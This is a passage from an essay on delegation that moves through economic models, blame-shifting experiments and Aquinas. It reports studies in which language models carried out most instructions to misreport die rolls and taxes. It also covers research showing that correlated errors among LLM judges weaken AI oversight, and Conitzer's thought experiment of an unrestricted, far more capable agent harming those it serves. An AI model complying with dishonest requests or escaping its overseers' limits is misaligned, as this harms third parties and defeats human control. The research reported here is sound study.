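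If Alice faces the same kind of decision many times, she could try both options and keep the better one. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm usually succeeds at this. But small differences take a long time to detect. In the first example, Alice would need to open about 27,000 boxes herself and leave another 27,000 to Bob before the difference in earnings stood out clearly from chance, though she would lose little by choosing wrongly in the meantime. If one bad decision could ruin her, trial and error is too risky, and Herrmann and colleagues recommend working out the expected value beforehand.

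### Wider reach

So far, Alice and Bob have faced the same decisions, but an agent may be able to face problems and take actions that the principal can't. An art dealer hears about private sales that a collector would never know of. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations that an AI system might enter but a person would not. In their third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two more boxes than Alice can.

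| Box | Equally likely contents | Average | Decision | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave closed | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob only |

Each of them comes across a random box among those within their reach. The published scores favour Bob, at −1.57 against −0.11, but they omit the losses avoided by keeping box 3 closed, which the other two examples counted. Here the expected payoffs also favour Bob. Alice earns 0.67 on average, and Bob would earn her 1.9, so she should delegate as long as he charges less than 1.23 per box.

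Herrmann and colleagues point out that if Bob's worst option is better for Alice than her own best one, she gains by delegating to him even if he tries to harm her. But she must be sure that none of his options is worse than her best one, and an agent that can do more will usually have some that are. For example, a collector who buys only at local auctions can overpay by a few thousand euros, but a dealer with access to private sales and her bank account could spend everything she has on a forgery.

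More options do no harm if the agent shares Alice's values and judges the options correctly, because he can leave the bad ones alone. Suppose Bob can also reach a sixth box, which costs Alice 20 to open. If he shares her values, he leaves it closed and still earns her 1.58 on average. But if he receives a secret commission for opening it, her average falls to −1.75. The commission would do no harm if he could reach only the first five boxes.

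If Alice can block the sixth box, she gets the 1.58 back without having to know about the commission, just as the publisher could limit the print run without knowing her sales manager's bias. But she has to recognise that the box is bad, and if she has never dealt with such boxes herself, she may have to rely on what Bob tells her is in them. This problem becomes central when the agent is more capable than its overseer.

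## Acts the principal cannot credibly or permissibly do itself

Alice gained by blocking a box that Bob might have opened. A principal can also gain by blocking one of her own options, because other people act on what they expect her to do.

Suppose shoplifters take €50 of goods from a shop ten times a year. The shopkeeper could sue a thief, who would then lose €300, but the lawsuit would cost her €500 and recover nothing. After each theft, she is better off not suing. The thieves know this and ignore her threats. So she gives a security firm the right to sue at her expense, and she can't withdraw that right for a year. The firm earns a fee on every case, so it will sue. If the thieves know about the arrangement, they stop stealing, and she saves €500 a year without paying for any lawsuits.

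She may be a better litigator than anyone at the firm, but $V_p$ in the condition for delegating is low because nobody believes she would go through with a lawsuit. The arrangement is risky, though, because a thief who steals anyway now costs her €550, more than all ten thefts did before.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a principal can make a threat credible by delegating it to an agent. His examples include extortionists who employ sadists to collect the money, and a government that conspicuously puts a military commander whose motives are known in charge. Whoever made the threat might shrink from carrying it out, or see no point in doing so once the threat had failed, but the agent would carry it out anyway.

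A buyer who promises to pay on delivery can refuse once he has the goods, so a cautious seller won't ship them. If the buyer first gives the money to an escrow agent, who must pay the seller when the goods arrive, the seller can ship without having to trust the buyer.

### Managers who sell too much

John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to competing companies. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the rival produces $q_2$, an owner earns most by producing

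$$q_1 = \frac{12 - q_2}{2}$$

When both owners do this, each produces 4 units. The price is 4 and each earns 16.

Suppose two competing producers each make 4 units and earn 16. One of them would earn 18 if her rival expected her to make 6, because he would cut his own output to 3 and the price would be 3. But he wouldn't believe her if she announced this plan, because he can work out that if he made 3, she would earn 20.25 by making only 4.5. Both would therefore still make 4. If she instead hires a manager whose contract visibly commits him to making 6, the rival's best response is to make 3. She then earns 18, and the rival's profit falls from 16 to 9.

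A fixed order can go badly wrong when demand is uncertain. If the price turned out to be 6 minus total output, the manager's 6 units would push it to zero. Fershtman and Judd therefore study owners who reward a manager for selling more but let him adapt to the market. In a simple version, the manager maximises profit plus a bonus $s_1$ for each unit, and produces

$$q_1 = \frac{12 + s_1 - q_2}{2}$$

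The owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to offset the bonus, so he costs her no more in total. Her best bonus is $(12 - s_2)/4$, where $s_2$ is the rival owner's bonus. If the rival pays no bonus, she should pay 3, and her firm again produces 6 while the rival's produces 3. If both owners pay the best bonus given what the other pays, each pays 2.4.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
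| Both owners run their own firms | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Only the first hires a manager | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both hire sales-minded managers | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| The second then takes back control | 5.6 and 3.2 | 3.2 | 17.92 and 10.24 |

When both owners hire managers, they are worse off than when they ran their own firms, but neither wants to be the only one to go back. Their customers gain from the lower price.

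Fershtman and Judd's own contract rewards a mixture of profit and sales revenue. It would have no effect in this example, because without costs profit and revenue are the same. Suppose instead that each unit costs 3 to make and the price is 15 minus total output. Their formula gives profit a weight of 0.2 and sales revenue a weight of 0.8, so each manager acts as if a unit cost 0.6 instead of 3. This has the same effect as a bonus of 2.4, and each firm again earns 11.52. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* calls the result rather paradoxical, since owners who care only about profit tell their managers to pursue something else.

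Owners of firms that compete by setting prices want the opposite kind of manager. Suppose each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Owners who set their own prices charge 4 and earn 32 each. If each instead hires a manager who loses a little pay for every unit sold, the managers charge about 4.36 and the owners earn 33.3 each. An owner wants her manager to keep the price high because the rival will then raise its price too. Sklivas (1987) found in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* that delegation makes competition tougher when firms choose quantities and softer when they choose prices.

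Managers could soften even quantity competition if their instructions depended on each other. Suppose each owner orders her manager to produce 3 units if the rival's manager has the same order, and 6 if he doesn't. If both owners give this order, the price is 6 and each firm earns 18. An owner who gave any other order would face a rival producing 6 and could earn at most 9. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces such results to later work on games that people play only once, through delegates with binding instructions. Competition authorities would probably regard these orders as a cartel. Fershtman and Judd leave out contracts that reward a manager for a competitor's profits, partly because such contracts may be illegal.

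### When rivals cannot see the contract

A hidden contract gives the rival no reason to cut his output. If he produced 3 because he believed the manager would produce 6, the owner could secretly tell the manager to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival who suspects this will ignore the manager, and each firm will earn 16 again. A public contract has the same problem if the owner can change it in a private letter.

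*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that a hidden contract can't commit the principal if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between her and the agent, and that the two have the same preferences about income and effort. Otherwise, hiring an agent can still change what rivals expect. For example, they may know that a manager with none of his own money in the firm will take risks that the owner would avoid, whatever his contract says.

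Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that companies seldom change these contracts, so rivals can learn from experience what a manager is trying to achieve, and that an owner wants rivals to know her manager's contract. She does want them to know the contract she hopes they will believe in, but once they believe in it, she has a reason to depart from it. The commitment is therefore only as strong as whatever stops her from doing so.

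Evidence from real companies is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested such predictions on executive pay data and could not confirm them. The effects of profits and sales on pay varied widely between firms and industries.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable but harder to interpret. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers earned more when they could use a delegate and reward him for making unfair offers, because responders accepted worse offers from him. But a refusal would also have cost the delegate his reward, so responders may have accepted to spare him that loss rather than because the proposer was committed to an unfair offer.

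### Delegating against one's own temptation

A government may need to guard against its own later temptation to break a promise. Suppose it promises low inflation, and employers and unions agree wages on that basis. A little unexpected inflation would then make labour cheaper and raise output, so the government is tempted to allow it. People foresee this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output.

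Kenneth Rogoff's solution, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A textbook version of the argument measures society's loss as

$$\pi^2 + \lambda\,(y - 2)^2$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation in percent, and $y$ is how far output is above its normal level, also in percent. Society would like output to be 2% above normal, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to that goal. Output depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected, $\pi^e$, and on an economic shock $u$:

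$$y = \pi - \pi^e + u$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$. If people expected no inflation, a government with this aim would choose 1% to gain some output. If they expected 1%, it would choose 1.5%. Expectations settle at 2%, where the gain in output no longer justifies more inflation. For any weight $\lambda$, average inflation is $2\lambda$ percent, and average output is no higher than it would be with zero inflation.

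A banker with a smaller $\lambda$ is less tempted, but also does less to steady output after a shock. In the table, shocks have a standard deviation of 2, and the loss is always calculated with society's weight of 1.

| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 0.31 (the best choice) | 0.6% | 24% | 6.9 |
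| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0% | 0% | 8 |

The government appoints the banker for his bias, even if he knows nothing that its own officials don't, whereas the publisher put up with her sales manager's bias because he knew more than she did. A banker with exactly the government's preferences would be useless here because he would give in to the same temptation.

The government must also be unable to overrule the central bank governor easily. A government that could break a promise about inflation could also break a promise to leave the bank alone. If people expect it to do so, appointing the governor changes nothing. Independence helps to the extent that dismissing a governor or amending a law is slower and more visible than allowing some inflation.

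Even when nothing prevents a principal from doing a task herself, she can harm herself merely by wanting to work hard. *Gaining Control by Losing Control* finds that when effort is costly, a principal who does the preparatory work herself does too much of it. The extra work increases the losses that arise later because the agent knows things about the project that she doesn't. She can avoid this by leaving the preparation to him.

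### Rules that bar the principal

In other cases, everyone would believe the principal, but a rule forbids her to act. Conflict-of-interest rules may require a minister with shares in energy companies to hand them to a trustee, who trades without telling her what she owns. Under the separation of powers, a detective who is sure a house contains stolen goods may need a judge's permission to search it, even if he is right as often as any judge. Licensing rules may stop a homeowner from rewiring her kitchen, however good she is at it.

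These rules exclude someone because of her position, her interests or her lack of a recognised qualification. Delegation respects such a rule when the reason for it doesn't apply to the agent. The trustee gains nothing from energy policy, the judge has no case to solve, and the electrician has passed an examination. The principal may get a worse result than she could have produced herself, but other people have better reason to rely on it. A lender who disregards accounts the translator drew up herself may accept the same figures from an independent accountant.

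Delegation evades a rule that requires an independent agent when the agent is only formally independent. A minister might phone a trustee with instructions, a judge might sign every request unread, and an electrician might certify wiring he has never seen. One test is whether the agent could refuse and the principal would have to accept the refusal. A hospital director who is barred from awarding a contract to her brother's company does little to make the decision independent by leaving it to a deputy whose promotion she decides.

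Some rules forbid an act no matter who performs it. Someone who may not bribe an official may not hire a consultant to do it either, and the law often treats what a person does through someone else as her own act. For instance, American courts can apply the limits on police searches to a private citizen who searches a house at the request of the police. Without such doctrines, anyone who could hire an agent could evade the rule.

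Contract law also limits delegation, to protect the person who is owed the work. A celebrity who has agreed to give a speech can't send someone else to read the same words, because the client paid for the celebrity to give it. When the law allows someone to delegate a duty, she usually remains liable if the substitute fails to perform it.

Public bodies often delegate for both good and bad reasons. A legislature that leaves the details of drug safety to an agency gets expertise it lacks, but it may also escape blame for unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher cite the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument that legislators give agencies broad mandates to avoid or disguise their responsibility for the results. They also cite Roland Vaubel's argument that the International Monetary Fund lets governments on both sides of a loan blame it for harsh conditions. Companies can also hire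 outsiders to take the blame. The McShane Group, which supplies interim executives to firms in trouble, advertised that permanent leaders could then take over "untainted" by resentment of the cuts.

### Who gets the blame

Such examples can't show how much blame matters, because the agency or the interim executive usually brings expertise as well. Experimenters can remove expertise as a factor by giving the agent a task that anyone could do.

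In Hamman and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, recipients got much less when principals hired agents to divide the money. Bartling and Fischbacher explain that the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether other people also excuse a principal who delegates. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a decision-maker A, a possible delegate B and two recipients. A could give everyone 5 points, worth 3 Swiss francs each, or give himself and B 9 points each and the recipients 1 each. In some sessions, A could also leave the choice to B, who knew no more than A and gained just as much from the unfair split. One recipient, chosen at random, could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

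The table gives the average number of points that recipients took away after an unfair split.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A himself | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after A delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| B, when A could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |

A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating to B. He earned an average of 5.93 points when he delegated, 4.80 when he chose the fair split and 4.73 when he chose the unfair one. Fear of punishment was clearly a motive, since 56% of decision-makers delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and recipients continued to excuse them.

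Delegation didn't make the unfair split more common in this experiment. When punishment was possible, the unfair split occurred in 39% of the 36 groups where A could delegate and 38% of the 32 where he couldn't, though these are small samples. Most delegates chose the fair split. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, principals hired agents repeatedly, so an agent who wanted more work may have had a reason to be selfish on the principal's behalf.

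Bartling and Fischbacher predict who gets blamed for an unfair split by measuring how much each person's action raised its probability. Before anyone moved, that probability was about 39%. A raised it only to 40% by delegating, since 40% of delegates chose the unfair split. B, the delegate, then raised it to 100% by choosing that split. A's share of the increase is under 2%. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so if A delegates to a die, he bears all of it.

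This measure predicted punishment better than those based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions, but it predicts too little punishment for A. When B chose the unfair split, A received about a quarter of the punishment given to the two of them. Recipients probably blamed him because he could have chosen the fair split. They also punished him less when a die roll produced the unfair split than when he chose it himself, although the measure treats him as fully responsible in both cases.

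Blame can shift even to someone who had no fair option. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, let decision-makers pass the choice to a person who could only pick between two unfair splits. Decision-makers who did so were punished less and earned more than those who chose an unfair split directly, and the intermediary was punished more than when the decision-maker chose. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People therefore seem to blame whoever makes the last choice, even when that choice hardly matters.

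### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation may also make it easier for people to live with their conduct when nobody can punish them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having participants roll a die in private and report ten rolls. They received one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

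Some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls, and others had to let a machine report them. They could tell it exactly what to report for each number, choose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

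| How participants reported | Honest, in both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for every number | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected people to cheat more when they could leave the details to the machine. They were surprised that honesty also fell, from 95% to 75%, among participants who wrote rules, because those participants still had to spell out every lie. Vague instructions therefore explain only part of the effect. The pattern held when they relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

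Moral cover changed what people asked for more than whether they delegated. In the second study, about half the participants chose the machine regardless of how they could instruct it, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when the instructions were vaguer. Avoiding embarrassment over a few cents may be too weak a motive to produce that effect, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's decision-makers stood to lose several francs.

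In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. A fourth study used a tax game in which 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically clear difference.

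The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Machine agents carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. The difference remained when each kind of agent received instructions meant for the other, so it didn't depend on how people addressed machines. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may comply at different rates.

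A principal who wants to cheat no longer risks a human agent's refusal after switching to a machine that complies with dishonest requests. An accountant who refuses to file a false return stops the fraud even if the client feels no guilt and fears no audit. Principals can also reduce the risk of refusal by selecting human agents who are willing to cheat. When Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent based on its past reports, the principals preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest ones more often when the agents were machines.

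Köbis and colleagues partly restored the obstacle to cheating by adding a warning to the machine's instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. Someone who wants the machine to cheat won't add such a ban, so the machine's provider would have to write one for each kind of task and attach it automatically.

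## What a separate agent adds

An agent's independence can benefit an honest client, though it hinders one who wants to cheat. An accountant who thinks for himself, for example, may notice a mistake his client has overlooked. She could not get this check from a tool that only does what she tells it, or by working harder on her own.

### A second opinion

Suppose a principal checks her own work and misses 10% of the faults in it. She asks someone else to check it too, and he is worse at it and misses 20%. If the two miss faults independently of each other, both miss only 2%. In general, if their miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

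$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same 8%. If he misses everything she misses, they both miss the same 10%, and she gains nothing by asking him.

A less accurate checker can therefore catch more of the principal's mistakes than a more accurate one, if its misses are less correlated with hers. If she misses 10% of faults, a checker who misses half of all faults, independently of her, leaves 5% undetected. A checker who also misses 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with hers, leaves 5.5%. An exact copy of the principal would save her time but would hardly help her find her own mistakes.

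Many developers now use one language model to check another, so it matters how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Even two unrelated people might agree more often than that, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. But pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

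*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues note that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and that the correlation they found between similarity and judges' scores does not establish causation.

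Newer models share even more of their errors in some tests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong about 4.9% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Disagreement with the second judge would expose about 40% of the first one's errors, instead of 92%.

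Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also share errors with a differently built kind of judge. The possible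 reasons it lists include unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

Voting does little to solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random on questions with four options would do just as well by that measure, so the figure doesn't show that the group knew nearly everything.

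Weaker models can help because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71% against 68%). A weak but different checker is probably more useful for raising objections than for voting, as long as someone can quickly tell whether an objection is right.

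*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers in this role by planting 150 faults in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the faults, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song also could not confirm the origin of some records and had to exclude them, which further weakens the evidence.

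A principal who wants an independent second opinion can't assume she will get one from another company's model or from a person with the same training as hers. She can test whether two checkers miss the same faults by planting known faults and recording which ones each finds. She should also keep her own verdict to herself until the other checker has reached his, or he may just agree with her.

### Initiative and the right to overrule

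A checker responds to existing work. An agent with his own purposes may also look for opportunities nobody asked him to find, but how hard he looks depends on what happens to his proposals.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but often approve whatever the directors propose, because they know too little to do anything else.

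A museum director and a curator have to choose the next exhibition. The director's favourite is worth $B$ to her, and the curator's favourite is worth $b$ to him. On average, she gets $\alpha B$ from his favourite, and he gets $\beta b$ from hers. Most other ideas would be disasters, so neither will choose blindly. By doing research, she finds out which exhibition is best with probability $E$, at a cost of $g_P(E)$. He finds out with probability $e$, at a cost of $g_A(e)$.

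If she keeps the final say, she picks her favourite when she has done the research successfully and otherwise approves what he proposes. Their payoffs are

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E), \qquad u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

If she gives him the final say, he picks his favourite when he knows it and otherwise takes her suggestion:

$$u_P = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)EB - g_P(E), \qquad u_A = e\,b + (1-e)E\beta b - g_A(e)$$

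Each of them does research until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For the curator, this means

$$\text{she has the final say: } (1-E)\,b = g_A'(e) \qquad \text{he has it: } (1-\beta E)\,b = g_A'(e)$$

When the director can overrule the agent, his findings matter only if she has found nothing, which happens with probability $1-E$. When he has the final say, he can always use what he finds, and his gain is reduced only by what her suggestion would have brought him anyway. Since $\beta$ is normally below 1, he searches harder when he decides. The director searches less once she has given up the decision, because her condition changes from $(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$ to $(1-e)B = g_P'(E)$.

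Suppose both favourites are worth 100, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.8, and research costs her $100E^2$ and him $62.5e^2$.

| | Director finds the best exhibition | Curator finds his | Director's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the final say | 26% | 59% | 54.1 |
| She gives it to him | 15% | 71% | 58.6 |
| She keeps it but is too busy to look | 0% | 80% | 64.0 |

She gains by giving up a right she could have used well. With these costs, giving it up is worthwhile as long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are above 0.5. If their tastes differ more than that, his extra research mostly turns up exhibitions she doesn't want.

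Here the director does even better if she is too busy to do any research herself. The curator knows that she will approve what he finds, so he looks as hard as he would if the decision were his alone, and she is spared the work. A director with free time could not get the same result by promising not to interfere, because even with the curator looking that hard, she would gain by doing some research of her own, and he would expect her to. Her lack of time works as a commitment not to interfere, like the contracts and appointments in the previous section.

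Not all supervision discourages effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast overruling with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. If the director checks the till more often, the curator will steal less. Overruling discourages him because it makes his discoveries worthless. The director should also keep decisions she already understands well. If she would know the best exhibition at least 80% of the time without research, she would be no better off when he finds his own favourite and insists on it.

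Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later, but only at a high cost. If closing an exhibition early costs the museum a lot, the curator knows the museum will do it only when his choice is very bad for it, so he still has most of his incentive to look for good exhibitions.

Giving away a decision may be harder than the model assumes. *Informal Authority In Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she can only promise informally not to. Suppose the director discovers that the curator's choice is worth nothing to her and that another exhibition would be worth 100. If she overrules him, he will never trust her promise again, and she will lose about 4.6 on each later exhibition. Keeping her word is therefore better for her only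 if she expects at least 22 more exhibitions.

The curator's initiative also depends on $b$, his own stake in the result. A program whose settings fix how long it searches will not search less because someone may overrule it. The principal can keep the final say over such an agent without reducing its effort, but she may lose a great deal by restricting what it may do.

### Agents kept to narrow service

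In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a thought experiment to explore how much the overseer may lose. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through the humans' memoirs. The ants stand for people, and the humans for an AI as far above people as people are above ants.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They are good at it, but they never study anything else, and when a disease kills the ants they have no idea what to do. Later versions give them a little more freedom:

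- The humans may study in their free time but still only build bridges and kill predators. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it.
- They may tell the ants what they know but may not intervene. They can explain where food is, but no ant can understand infectious disease.
- They may act on what they know, but only in ways that the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal is forbidden, and many colonies collapse.

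Christiano's ceiling applies in each case. The humans could have saved the colonies but let them die because the ants had no concept of the cure.

Conitzer also shows the danger of removing the limits. In another memoir, the humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals next to the ants and spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans, but they can't foresee it or understand it afterwards.

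The safety case for narrow service depends on this difference. If the humans only build bridges and spear predators, a colony that dies of fungus would have died without them too. If the humans may do anything, they can leave the ants worse off than before. The ants can also give the humans more freedom later, but may be unable to take it back. Suppose one colony in ten eventually dies of something that only unrestricted humans could prevent. If saving those colonies is the only benefit of freedom, it is worth granting only if free humans would destroy fewer than one colony in ten. The ants can learn from experience how often colonies die of disease, but they have no way to estimate how often free humans would destroy colonies.

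The restrictions may not be safe either. Conitzer notes that humans who are allowed only to redirect ants could send them towards anteaters for the satisfaction of rescuing them. The case for restrictions is also weaker when the outside danger is greater. Ants who know that a fungus will soon reach every colony have little to lose by letting the humans try something the ants can't understand.

People are better placed than the ants if they can judge results without understanding methods. A patient who knows no chemistry can still learn from a trial that a drug works. The ants could similarly allow an antifungal in one colony and see whether that colony survives, though they would not notice any harm that was slow or far away. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for an AI kept within such limits, but asks them to acknowledge what they would be giving up. Giving that up seems reasonable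 if it avoids the anteater farms, as long as nobody can tell what a much more capable agent would do with its freedom and its mistakes could be permanent.

### Ends that consist in acting

The curator's initiative and the second checker's judgement are useful for their results, but sometimes a principal also values the agent's action in itself. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, takes this distinction from Aristotle. In *The Governance of Things in General*, question 103 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he contrasts a builder, whose goal is the house, with a harpist, whose goal is the playing. Someone who wants a house can let anyone build it, but a mother who wants her son to play the harp needs him to play it himself.

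Most real cases mix the two kinds of end. A teacher sets exercises she could finish in a minute so that her pupils learn. Parents who let a teenager choose his own subjects may want him to get better at choosing, but they may also simply want him to live his own life. An empire that grants a colony independence may hope to save money, or expect the inhabitants to govern better because they know the country. It may also believe that they should govern themselves even if they do it worse.

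To separate these motives, one can imagine a principal that can do anything, knows everything, never makes a mistake and never changes its mind. Most of the reasons for delegating would not apply to it.

| Reason for delegating | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Scarce time, cheap agents, cheap checking | No, because acting costs the principal nothing |
| An agent who knows more or can do more | No, because there is no such agent |
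| A second opinion | No, because there are no errors to find |
| Initiative | No, because there is nothing left to discover |
| Commitment | No, because the principal will keep its word anyway |
| Rules that bar the principal | Only if the decision rightly belongs to someone else |
| Practice that builds a skill | No, because the principal can give the skill directly |
| Ends that consist in the agent's acting | Yes |

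The last reason holds however powerful the overseer is. If the goal is for a girl to climb a mountain by her own effort, carrying her to the top doesn't achieve it. Even an all-powerful being can't do the climbing for her and also have her climb it herself, because that is a contradiction.

### Why God would act through creatures

Theologians have long had to explain why a God who could do everything himself would leave anything to others. In question 22, *God's Providence*, Aquinas separates planning from carrying out the plan. He says God plans everything directly, down to the smallest detail. It is fitting for a king to have ministers, but a king who doesn't know what they are to do has a defect. God carries out the plan, however, by governing lower things through higher ones. He does this out of an abundance of goodness, not a lack of power, so that creatures can also have the dignity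 of being causes.

In question 103, Aquinas considers the objection that an earthly king needs ministers only because he can't do everything or be everywhere, and that one agent is better than many if one is enough. He replies that being good and causing good in others is a greater perfection than only being good. God therefore resembles a teacher who gives his pupils knowledge and also makes them able to teach. If God did everything alone, creatures would lack the perfection of causing good in others, which is one of the ways they can resemble him.

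Only some of the things God acts through are agents in the sense of having some freedom to decide. Aquinas compares natural things to arrows that an archer has aimed. Human beings deliberate and choose, so God also governs them through commands, prohibitions, rewards and punishments.

People often choose badly. Aquinas says that someone responsible for the whole universe allows some defects for the sake of the whole, since there would be no lions if no animal were killed, and no patient martyrs without tyrants. But he also holds that God causes even free choices. A critic can therefore ask why God did not give people the dignity of acting and also cause them always to choose well. A human principal accepts some bad results because she can't control her agent completely, but that limit does not apply to Aquinas's God. The value of creatures' acting explains why God would delegate, but does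 not by itself explain why the agents fail.

In question 105, Aquinas rejects the view that creatures only seem to act, so that when a fire appears to heat something, God alone is heating it. He argues that things would then have their powers for no purpose. It would also suggest that God lacks power, because a strong cause can make its effects into causes too. God does act in everything that acts, by giving it its power and keeping it in existence, but the fire still does the heating.

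### Malebranche's opposing view

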